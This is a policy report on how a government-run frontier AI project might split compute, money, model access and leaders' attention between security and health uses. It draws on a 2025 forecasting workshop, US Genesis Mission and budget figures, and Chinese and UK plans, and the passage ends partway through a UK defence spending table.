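# How state-run advanced AI projects divide capability between security and health

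## What would a state-run AI project have to divide?

In a state-run AI project, a government decides when a model's training starts and stops and obtains the finished model for its own use. As of December 2026, no government has disclosed such a project at the frontier, and companies build the most capable general AI models. A government running a frontier project would have to divide the new system's work between security uses (defence, intelligence, cyber operations, weapons design and anything else that protects or extends state power) and health uses (disease research, drug development, public health and research on ageing). The choice would matter most in the system's first months, while access to it was still scarce.

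Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), drew up this two-part definition for a forecasting workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Both parts must hold. If the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never takes the model, the project is still private. It is also private if a law makes the company hand over a copy of a model it trained on its own schedule. The definition is otherwise fairly loose. Officials need not choose the training data, a contractor may keep its own copy, and some parts of the government, such as a health ministry, may get no access at all.

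A state-run AI project could take five forms. A government laboratory can do all the training itself (Lawrence Livermore, which the US Department of Energy owns and a private partner operates, would count as one). The government can coordinate two or more laboratories, public or private, in a consortium. It can sign a contract with a single willing company. It can compel an unwilling one, for instance under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Or it can nationalise the training, in the narrow sense that a company begins it and a government laboratory finishes it.

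In that last case, a company counts as a government laboratory if the government takes it over before the decisive training run, but not after, because the definition requires government control of the training. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for public ownership of both companies if investors desert them. Whether that would create a state-run project depends on what the companies still had left to train when the government took over.

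### Governments in late 2026: customers, funders and regulators

The US government already uses frontier models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a joint initiative by several departments and industry to find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure, and the Treasury said it would keep using frontier AI for this kind of defence. The government also funds AI work, notably through the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI and federal computing to science, health and national security.

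The government has done less as a regulator. An executive order of mid-2026 lets companies volunteer new models for government testing before release. The Cairo Review describes the government's position under this arrangement as evaluator, early user and partner, but "not as owner or operator". Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to have an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that no new law supported any of these measures at the start of December. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the power to block training runs. That power would roughly meet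 the first half of the definition but not the second. Public shareholdings, which Fortune (2026) reported that both the White House and Senator Bernie Sanders were discussing in June, would meet neither half unless the shares came with control over training and a copy of the model.

China's government has stronger means of controlling its companies, including model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models). The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize laboratories outright.

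A government may have to decide how to divide AI capacity well before it owns any. The Cairo Review expects the US government to escalate in stages, demanding first information, then a say over releases, and then closer integration, which includes directing how companies allocate their capacity. At that third stage, officials would already be deciding whose work runs first.

Official terms are a poor guide to whether a state is running a frontier AI project. In November 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the new name is not evidence of such a project. The office's programmes continued as before, and federal documents use "Super Intelligence" for the same technologies they used to call "artificial intelligence", as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence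 Office* (2026) explains.

### What copying does not solve

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The weights can also be stolen. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing them from US companies and so has fuller access to those companies' models than the US government has. If a model is simply a file to copy, a government would have nothing to divide, since it could give one copy to the defence ministry and another to the health ministry.

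A state-run project would have to divide its computing capacity, because a copy of a model does nothing until it runs on chips. Suppose a government's cluster can run 10,000 copies of its new model at once. If 8,000 of them search for software flaws, 2,000 are left to design drugs, and sending the health ministry the weights would not add to that number unless the ministry has its own cluster. Now suppose the rules reserve 3,000 copies for health but let security agencies take them in an emergency, and an emergency is in force 40% of the time. Health then gets an average of 1,800 copies, or 18% of the cluster instead of the promised 30%, and also loses any work the interruptions spoil.

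Besides security and health, training the next model also needs part of the cluster. If it takes half, only 5,000 copies of the current model remain for all other work, and a 30% share for health falls to 1,500. Better software or more chips would ease the shortage later, so the hard part is dividing early capability.

The size of the project also matters to people outside it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single US project, under direct government control, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. Such a project might buy up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would in effect ban other frontier projects without a law. Medical researchers who now buy access to models from companies would then depend on how the government divided its capability between security and health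 for access to anything newer.

Compute is the easiest scarce input to count, but several others constrain a project in the same way:

- Specialist staff work on one problem at a time, and security rules shrink the pool. One workshop participant warned that military or intelligence involvement might exclude foreign nationals, a real cost given who works at the leading laboratories.
- Laboratory capacity limits how many of a model's ideas anyone can test. A high-containment laboratory that spends a month on a suspected weapon cannot spend that month on tuberculosis.
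- Sensitive data are easy to copy, but permission to use them is not. Patients who agreed to medical research have not agreed to let an intelligence agency hold their records, and classified data cannot move to a hospital's computers.
- A government can publish a result or keep it secret, and it cannot do both. Secrecy withholds the result from every outside laboratory that might have built on it.

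The form of the project affects these limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares companies, national governments and a US-led project of allied states as builders of advanced AI. It finds that a national project may be the most secure because it can impose strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards. Those standards would probably also keep most hospital researchers out.

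### Four measures of a division

"Half for health" can mean at least four things: half the money, half the compute, equal access to the best model, or half of the leaders' attention. Health's share of each can easily differ. Suppose a project gives health 40% of its budget. If health researchers spend most of their money on clinical trials and laboratory work while the security agencies spend theirs on chips, health could end up with 10% of the compute. Both sides may use the newest model, or the security agencies may keep it to themselves for a year and give health researchers the previous one. The head of government may also get daily briefings on cyber operations but only two a year on cancer research.

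The US government shows a mild version of the same mismatch. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that the Department of Defense has the larger budget, while the Department of Energy, a civilian department, has more high-performance computing. Access to AI models doesn't follow budget or computing power very closely. The National Security Agency could reportedly work with Mythos while Anthropic was withholding the model from the public and giving it only to selected organisations.

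Attention is the vaguest of the four, though appointments give some indication of it. In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). No specifically medical body is on that list. These choices are some evidence of who will get the president's attention, but almost none of who will get chips.

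Funding figures are comparable only if they come from the same stage of the budget process. A president requests a sum, a legislature enacts a different one, an agency announces a commitment, and some of that money eventually pays for work. Similarly, compute that an agency has promised is not comparable to compute that researchers have used.

Some uses are also hard to classify as security or health. Breaking into a foreign network is a security use and designing a drug for Alzheimer's disease is a health use, but biodefence (protection against biological weapons and dangerous outbreaks) and military medicine are both. A vaccine against an engineered virus may also work against its natural relatives, and better treatment for blood loss helps both soldiers and car-crash victims. The overlap appears in legislation too. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for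 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported in May 2026, has a section on the intelligence agencies' "biological intelligence activities".

Health's share of a project can depend on how one counts work that serves both security and health. If a project spends 60% of its compute on pure security work, 15% on pure health work and 25% on biodefence and military medicine, health's share is 15% or 40%, depending on whether biodefence and military medicine count as health. It seems best to report this overlap separately and to ask of each item in it whether civilians will get the result.

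### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Predictions of a state-run AI project had circulated for some time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, claimed in 2024 that a US government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. But Anderson-Samways and Delaney found no predictions based on a structured forecasting method. They listed 82 candidate participants, invited 26 and recruited 11: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory.

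The group met online for three hours. After some training in forecasting, each participant gave a private estimate with reasons. The organisers then revealed everyone's estimates under pseudonyms, showed the group data on past technologies and held a discussion, and the participants gave final figures. Nobody had to agree with anybody. (The method is called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".)

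The organisers used the name AIR-10 for a system that makes leading teams ten times faster at research on AI algorithms. Their main question was how likely a US-government-led project is to build and acquire the first such system, assuming that someone in the United States develops one by the end of 2035. The average answer was 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a 90% interval, the range in which an ideal forecaster with all available information would probably land. These intervals averaged 11% to 61%.

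The 34% splits into 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single contractor, 4% each for a government laboratory and nationalisation, and 3% for legal compulsion. Participants liked the consortium because the government would not have to pick a winner, and because it might need coordination more than new money from Congress. They thought a government laboratory unlikely because such laboratories are far behind the companies in compute and especially in talent. The main reason for expecting any state-run project was national security, above all the prospect of China catching up. The main reasons against were that the government prefers to let companies lead and may be too slow.

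Past cases suggested a higher number. The organisers had classified 35 past US innovations, and the share led by the government ranged from 23% for earlier AI systems to 78% for megaprojects. A simple model that weighted all five groups equally gave 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these data, but only slightly, and first estimates closely predicted final ones (an R² of 0.9).

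The participants then assumed that a US-led project had succeeded and, on average, put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it at 46%. The experts said 53% and the forecasters 40%. Four participants reasoned that a security agency would probably house the project because its main purpose would be national security. Others mentioned bad optics and the Energy Department's computers. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance that a security agency controls the first such system, still assuming that it appears in the United States by 2035.

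The workshop had only eleven participants, five of them experts. If one expert had answered 25 points lower, the experts' average would have dropped by five points, so the gap between the two groups means little. The panel also came partly from the organisers' own networks, and evidence that methods of this kind work over a decade or more is limited, as Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge. The workshop does show that informed people considered a state-run project a real possibility in 2025, that they disagreed widely, and that talking to one another hardly changed their minds. Their forecasts probably understate the chance that a government ends up holding a very powerful model by any route, because the question excluded cases where the government acquires a system after a company has built it, which three participants thought more likely.

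Newer forecasts cover different questions. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, stood at 20% in October 2025, with 82 forecasters, for a takeover of any US AI company or project before 2029. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, on the play-money market Manifold, stood at 21% in February 2026 for control before 2030. Octagon AI, a site that relays prediction markets, showed about 40% in June 2026 for government control of an AI company or project before 2030. These forecasts could count a takeover after training, which the workshop would not have counted, so the rise from 20% to 40% is no reason to revise the 34%. It may not be a trend either, because the deadlines and forecasters differ. All three readings predate the Super Intelligence Force and the companies' autumn calls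 for binding limits.

Even a perfect forecast of who will control the project would not show how it will be used. The workshop counted the Department of Energy as civilian, but the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. A defence ministry could use much of its cluster to work on vaccines. The 54% chance of civilian control is therefore not a 54% chance that health comes first, and neither the workshop nor the markets covered what the controlling agency would run on its cluster.

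## How does the United States divide its public AI effort now?

The Genesis Mission provides the closest public evidence of how a US agency would use a shared AI cluster. It brings cancer research and nuclear weapons design into one programme with a common computing platform, and the agencies involved have published some of their planned spending. It is not a state-run frontier project, because companies supply the advanced general models that its researchers use.

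President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear warheads. In February 2026 it published a first list of 26 challenges for AI. IFP, a think tank, found that most of them grew out of the laboratories' existing projects. Its summary of the list includes fusion power, cheaper nuclear clean-up, and more and better nuclear weapons, but mentions no diseases. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* argued that these first challenges did not fit the department's description of Genesis as a push for scientific discovery.

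The first funding competition had no disease topic either. In March the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Of the 21 topics, biotechnology was the closest to medicine, so medical researchers had to fit their proposals under other headings. The call left out the security challenges because they had their own route to funding. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, was handling them "through a separate mechanism", according to department slides.

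Medicine got its own challenges in the Genesis Mission on 22 July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme of more than 15 agencies, which contribute money, data and facilities. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the number at 20. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) joined and took the causes of chronic disease as its main challenge. HHS also promised data from three of its agencies: the drug regulator; the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research; and ARPA-H, which backs high-risk health projects. NIH calls its part the Bio Genesis Mission and aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years.

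### How the shared platform works

The platform connects computers, data, models and laboratory equipment that researchers would otherwise have to arrange separately. In the Energy Department's slides, the lowest layer is hardware: supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, smaller systems at other laboratories, and servers from cloud companies. Software above it moves data and isolates secure areas for sensitive work. The next layer has catalogues of datasets and models, and services for training and running models and simulating physical systems. AI agents can then chain these services together. A separate system checks who each user is, what they may access and how much computing time they have.

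A team studying a rare childhood cancer could find tumour data in the catalogue, adapt an existing model to them on a supercomputer, have agents rank possible drug targets, and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory. The results would go back into the model for another round. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that Brian Spears, the programme's technical director, has this sort of "closed, self-reinforcing" loop in mind. The first funding round gives 342 organisations access.

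The department's Office of Science funds the teams that build the American Science Cloud, the main shared environment, and a consortium that develops models and software for it. NNSA funds its own platform teams, which collaborate with the civilian ones.

The new machines are small by industry standards. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, reports about 10,000 AI chips each for Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne, and calls both "modest". According to the Department of Energy (2026), companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in computing credits, model access, expertise and cash on top of the federal money.

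HHS provides patient data and medical expertise, and the Energy Department provides most of the computing. Medical researchers on the platform therefore depend on the Energy Department's rules for sharing supercomputer time. The Energy Department or its NNSA branch takes part in 17 of the 18 challenges the White House described in July (the exception is the Interior Department's work on natural resources).

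### What the 18 challenges are for

The table below sorts the 18 challenges by the benefit that the White House description puts first, whichever agencies take part. "Security" here means weapons and nuclear security, and "both" means that health and security each have a direct claim on the result. Several labels are debatable, so the last column gives the best case for a different one. (NSF is the National Science Foundation, NIST the federal standards institute and CDC the public health agency within HHS.)

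| Challenge | Agencies | Main purpose | Case for another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root causes of chronic disease | HHS, Environmental Protection Agency, NSF, Energy | Health | – |
| Childhood cancer | HHS, Energy | Health | – |
| Drug discovery and clinical translation | HHS, Energy, War | Health | Both, if military medicine picks the targets |
| Veterans' health | Veterans Affairs, Energy | Health | Both, since the patients are former soldiers |
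| Buildings and transport infrastructure | Transportation, Energy | Neither | – |
| Electricity grid | Energy | Neither | Security, as critical infrastructure |
| Natural resources | Interior | Neither | Security, through critical minerals |
| Microelectronics | Energy | Neither | Security, a stated use of the chips |
| Industrial biology | Energy, HHS, NSF, War, Interior, Agriculture | Neither | Health, since NIH counts it as its own |
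| Weapons components and systems | War, NNSA | Security | – |
| Space data | NASA, Energy | Neither | – |
| Autonomous laboratories | Energy, HHS, NSF, NIST | Neither | Health, if they mostly test drugs |
| Quantum systems | Energy, War | Neither | Security, through navigation and timing |
| Predicting living systems | HHS, Energy, NSF, War, Agriculture | Neither | Health, since NIH counts it as its own |
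| Materials designed for a purpose | Energy | Neither | – |
| Detecting and tracing biological threats | CDC, Homeland Security, War, Energy, NIST, Agriculture | Both | Security, since tracing an attacker comes before treatment |
| Materials for nuclear deterrence | NNSA | Security | – |
| Tracing nuclear materials and debris | NNSA | Security | – |

On this reading, four challenges are for health, three for weapons and nuclear security, one for both and ten for neither. NIH would count more as health. Its *Bio Genesis Mission* focuses on six of the challenges, including industrial biology, living systems and biological threats, and adding the veterans' challenge makes seven. One could also count microelectronics, quantum systems and biological threats as security, which would double that total to six.

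The Department of War takes part in six challenges, and HHS or its public health agency is a partner in four of those six. Much of the biology in Genesis is therefore dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes) from the outset. The White House placed the four health challenges under a heading about longer, healthier lives, but none of the 18 challenges focuses on the biology of ageing.

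The number of challenges is weak evidence of priorities because challenges can differ enormously in size. One programme to certify nuclear components could cost more than all four health challenges combined. The list also overlaps with older lists. FedScoop reports that the total grew from 26 to 33, and at least four of the 18 kept their February titles.

### Whose $5 billion?

The White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from all the participating agencies together. Skinner (2026) reported that 278 Energy Department awards would share up to that amount, but the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), published the same day as the White House announcement, lists the 278 projects without mentioning $5 billion. They are the winners of the $293 million call from March.

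Skinner's version also doesn't fit the amounts offered. Five billion dollars across 278 projects is an average of $18 million each, but the call offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 and large teams $6 million to $15 million. The upper limit was not firm, since one nuclear energy project won $60 million over three years, but the department describes that award as the largest. If the total is still about $293 million, the average is roughly $1 million. The department may also cancel an award during negotiations, so a selected project may get no money.

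Several agencies announced their own sums, at different stages of commitment:

| Agency | Sum | Period | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | More than $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Partly obligated, partly planned |
| Department of War | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | "On track to commit" |
| Department of War | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Planned |
| NSF | $400 million | Four years | Award announced |
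| NSF | $83 million | – | Award announced |
| NSF | Up to $100 million | – | Open call |
| Department of Energy | $293 million | Fiscal 2026 call | Projects selected |
| Department of Energy | $320 million | From December 2025 | Awarded |

(An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed grant. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.)

These sums add up to about $3.9 billion, which leaves at least $1.1 billion of the White House's $5 billion total unexplained. The gap could be larger, because the White House may not have counted every item in the table. If it counted both the NIH and Department of War figures, NIH accounts for about 24% of the total and the Department of War for about 30%. These shares are not a split between health and security spending, because NIH's figure includes work on biological threats and the Department of War's includes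 some medicine.

Security and health overlap considerably in the Department of War's main project, the Digital Biosecurity Forge (DB-FORGE). The department is building this high-performance computing environment with Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Skinner puts its budget at $30 million in fiscal 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027, about an eighth of the department's two-year Genesis money. How much of DB-FORGE to count towards health depends mostly on whether civilian researchers can use it and publish what they find.

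### New money and relabelled money

Much of the Genesis money seems to predate Genesis. IFP traces most of the Energy Department's $320 million and $293 million to its regular annual budget, including work that the Office of Science already funded. Lockwood believes the department took the $293 million from its offices' research budgets, renamed it and made the same offices compete to get it back. He also notes that the $320 million package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme older than Genesis. Lockwood is partly inferring this from the outside, but IFP's account supports his main point.

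IFP identifies additional money in a July 2025 budget law, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for NNSA. Congress passed the law four months before Genesis existed, so Genesis inherited the money rather than prompting Congress to provide it. Still, this is one of the few cases where Congress itself divided AI funding between civilian science and nuclear security, with 43% going to nuclear security.

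In *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described the $1.2 billion as funding "aligned to these challenge areas", in which NIH had already been investing, and said that new funding calls would follow. Spread evenly over two years, the sum is about 1.3% of NIH's budget each year. MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* reports that the department has also been "aligning" research funds for biomanufacturing, human health and biosecurity with Genesis. Neither agency has published how much it would have spent on the same research without the programme.

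Relabelling existing funding can still change what researchers do. A cancer laboratory whose grant stays the same benefits if the new label brings access to a supercomputer and hospital data. But adding the $5 billion to existing research budgets would count much of the money twice.

President Trump's 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department Office of AI and Quantum, which would support Genesis and its supercomputers, but did not directly request money for Genesis. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* explains that the $1.2 billion would come from infrastructure and climate funds approved under President Biden. Before the July summit, IFP reported that the House had signalled it would leave the money out and that the Senate had not decided.

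### The defence request and the NIH cut

The request for military AI and autonomy is about 17 times the Genesis total. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". Much of this money would probably buy drones and other equipment rather than compute for general models, so comparing the combined $84 billion with NIH's $1.2 billion would misrepresent how the government divides AI between security and health.

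Almost all of the $84 billion requested for the two AI programmes depends on a special law. The Department of War asked for $1.45 trillion in total, which officials round to $1.5 trillion. Of this, $1.1 trillion is discretionary, meaning that Congress would provide it in the regular annual bills. The other $350 billion is mandatory, and Congress would have to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Only $1 billion of the AI money is discretionary. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a total mandatory request of $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". This figure should not be added to the $84 billion, because the two probably overlap. The same document includes $650 million for a hospital ship, so the defence request also contains some medical spending.

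The research budgets go the other way:

| Budget | Enacted 2026 | Requested 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, total | $1.01 trillion | $1.45 trillion | +44% |
| NIH | $47.2 billion | $41.2 billion | −13% |
| ARPA-H | $1.5 billion | $0.95 billion | −37% |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | $8.4 billion | $7.1 billion | −15% |
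| Pentagon basic research | $2.35 billion | $2.14 billion | −9% |
| Pentagon applied research | $7.16 billion | $6.09 billion | −15% |

The Pentagon research figures come from the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*, and most of the others come from Harvard. The NIH cut is about $6 billion in Harvard's comparison and $5.2 billion in other accounts, probably because the request moves a $994 million environmental health institute from NIH to the CDC and the smaller figure excludes that transfer. The National Cancer Institute would gain $9 million, and every other NIH institute, including the one for ageing, would lose money. The infectious disease institute would take the largest cut, $1.8 billion, while the Department of War plans to raise DB-FORGE's much smaller budget from $30 million to $150 million.

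As well as moving research money from health to defence, this request would cut the Pentagon's basic and applied research by $1.28 billion, almost exactly what the Department of War has promised Genesis for the same year. Basic and applied research make up about 2% of the department's requested spending on research, development and testing, most of which goes on later stages such as building and testing weapons. The administration appears to favour military capability it can field soon over long-term science in both sectors. The Energy Department's biological and environmental research programme would also lose more than half its budget.

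### What Congress has done

Congress largely refused or softened a similar set of cuts for fiscal 2026. It gave NIH $47.2 billion, 0.9% more than the year before, and held ARPA-H at $1.5 billion. But Pentagon funding fell by 9.7% for basic research and 5.3% for applied research, according to Harvard's preliminary figures. The Department of War's total enacted budget for 2026 was about 21 times NIH's. Under the president's request for 2027, it would be 35 times NIH's.

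For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee has again rejected the NIH cut. Its bill, approved in June on a party-line vote of 34 to 28, would raise NIH's budget by 0.2%, according to *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The bill would cut the CDC by $1 billion, including programmes on chronic disease and HIV prevention, but spend more on the agency's work on emerging threats. It would also add to the stockpile of emergency medical supplies and take $237 million from a programme that prepares hospitals for disasters. The committee seems more willing to protect laboratory research and public health work that resembles defence than everyday prevention.

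The Senate Appropriations Committee published its defence and health bills on 16 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* sets a base of $209.9 billion for those departments, compared with $189.3 billion in the House bill. The larger total leaves more room for medical research, but it also has to pay for schools and job programmes.

The Senate's defence bill would provide $1.072 trillion. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that the bill moves $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular budget because appropriators are uneasy about funding defence through reconciliation. When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the bill, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, called deterrence a project "bigger than one-time surges of cash". Some of the $69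 billion may be for AI and autonomy. The Congressional Research Service reported in September that the House committee's version had only the $1 billion in discretionary money for the Autonomous Warfare Group and nothing for the AI Arsenal.

None of these bills is law. By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. Akin expected the Senate drafts to serve as bargaining positions and never reach a vote. A stopgap law funds the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Patty Murray, who is due to lead Senate appropriations, complained that the drafts leave "crumbs for everyone else" after defence.

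The election makes the mandatory request much harder to pass. Congress has funded the Department of War this way before. The department's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* records that the July 2025 law gave it $152.3 billion, available until September 2029. A Democratic majority seems unlikely to do the same for a Republican president's weapons programmes, so the request would probably have to pass in the few weeks the current Congress has left. The most dramatic proposals on both sides, $84 billion for military AI and a $6 billion cut to NIH, may therefore go largely unenacted.

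Agencies may also spend less than Congress enacts, so an NIH budget of $47.2 billion does not guarantee that much research. Democratic appropriators want to restrict "pocket rescissions", in which the White House proposes cancelling funds so late in the year that they expire before Congress acts.

### Which of the four measures can be filled in?

Money is the easiest of the four to find in public records. The records show what Congress enacted for NIH and for defence, and what each side of the 2027 argument wants, but they do not report AI spending on the same basis for NIH and defence. NIH counts biology that it has "aligned" with Genesis, the Department of War counts weapons and autonomy programmes, and the Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its analysis. Any single percentage for health's share of federal AI money would therefore depend mostly on the definitions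 used.

We can judge only roughly how leaders divide their attention between security and health. The White House listed health first among its challenges and featured the HHS secretary prominently in the announcement, but prominence in a press release requires little commitment. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the Super Intelligence Force points towards security.

Access to the best model is even harder to compare. Genesis award winners can use commercial models through the platform, but the announcements do not name the models or state who gets new ones first. The National Security Agency's reported access to Mythos suggests that security agencies can get new models early, but it does not show whether medical researchers had to wait for an equivalent model, or for how long.

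The largest gap in the public record is compute, the resource a state-run project would most need to divide. The Energy Department names its civilian supercomputers, and outsiders know their approximate size. The Genesis announcements do not break down computing time by purpose, and NNSA's challenges are funded separately, so they do not appear in the list of 278 projects. Nobody outside government can say how much AI compute the military and intelligence agencies run on classified networks, or how much of it they rent from companies.

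Public records don't show how many AI chips security agencies run in secret, and that number could greatly change health's share of government AI compute. Suppose health researchers get 5,000 of the roughly 20,000 chips in Lux and Equinox. Their share is 25% if the government has no other AI compute, 12.5% if security agencies secretly run another 20,000 comparable chips, and 5% if they secretly run 80,000.

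## How do other governments divide theirs?

Since the start of 2025, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Russia have all published plans for AI, medicine or both. None of these plans divides computing time between security and health. Funding is easier to trace in the UK and the EU than in China or Russia, though most of the British and EU figures are for planned spending rather than payments made. As in the United States, the evidence comes from research programmes, defence plans and the rules for shared computers.

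### China: military-civil fusion and "AI Plus"

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Beijing wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence groups to work more closely with civilian companies and universities. China's leaders hope this will help them match and eventually surpass US military power. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology companies to adapt civilian products for the armed forces.

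CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions, and many advertise dual-use technology on their websites. But 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, so the older defence industry still has a central role. CSET is unsure whether the fusion policy caused any of this. Private companies might have pursued a growing military market without it.

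The civilian side has its own plan, usually called "AI Plus". In *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), China's central government tells ministries and provinces to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Health gets one sentence, in a paragraph on livelihoods that also covers culture, care for the elderly and smart housing. That sentence proposes health assistants for everyone and more AI in diagnosis, health management and health insurance. The science section is about faster discovery in general, and none of the six fields includes a goal for drug development or research on ageing.

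So the plan treats health mainly as a service to deliver, which may be sensible where doctors are scarce. An article in the state-run China Daily argues that AI diagnosis is easy to replicate and could help local clinics that lack specialists. Such software could reach patients years before a new drug does, but it would use a powerful model to spread existing medicine rather than find new treatments.

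National security gets even less space, appearing in a clause of the governance section next to policing and disaster relief. Neither passage mentions a sum of money. The State Council also wants a national network to link data centres and match compute supply with demand, but it reserves no part of it for hospitals or security agencies.

More detailed budgets would not necessarily reveal China's split. Suppose a company uses a health research grant to develop software that reads X-rays, then uses a tax break to adapt it to satellite images. The grant would count as health spending and the tax break as support for industry, although both helped build a military product. The PLA notices don't reveal the split either, because CSET reports the number of contracts each group won, not their value. One command system could cost more than a hundred small software orders. The data also omit any contracts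 that the PLA awarded in secret.

### The United Kingdom: separate computers, uncertain totals

The United Kingdom separates its public research computing from its military computing more clearly. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) describes the AI Research Resource, two publicly funded machines for academics, public researchers and small and medium-sized companies. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 from Intel. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the two by 2030. It has also committed £1 billion, which may include some of that money, to expanding public compute twentyfold.

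Several health projects already use Isambard-AI. Imperial College London's *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data* describes a model that will learn from medical records, X-rays, laboratory results and genetic data. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* lists heart disease and cancer among the first year's research topics, along with climate, farming and AI safety. No share for health has been published, although some competitions favour it. When UKRI, the main public research funder, offered 2 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), it encouraged projects that served any of the government's five missions, which included the National Health Service, economic growth and safer streets.

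Medical researchers face stiff competition for this computing time even though the armed forces are not among the listed users. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's Sovereign AI unit, which backs start-ups, received requests for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million a year if every chip ran continuously. The applicants were building drug discovery platforms, cybersecurity tools and frontier models, so some of the civilian computing time goes to security work too. A separate *AI open access call* offers researchers up to 8 million hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's annual maximum.

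The military plans are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026, which covers the four financial years to 2029/30. Four items are explicitly for AI:

| Item | Planned over four years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Getting AI to the front line quickly |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | £100 million | Decision support and preparation for "Transformational AI" |
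| Land command and control | £80 million | Faster decisions by army commanders |
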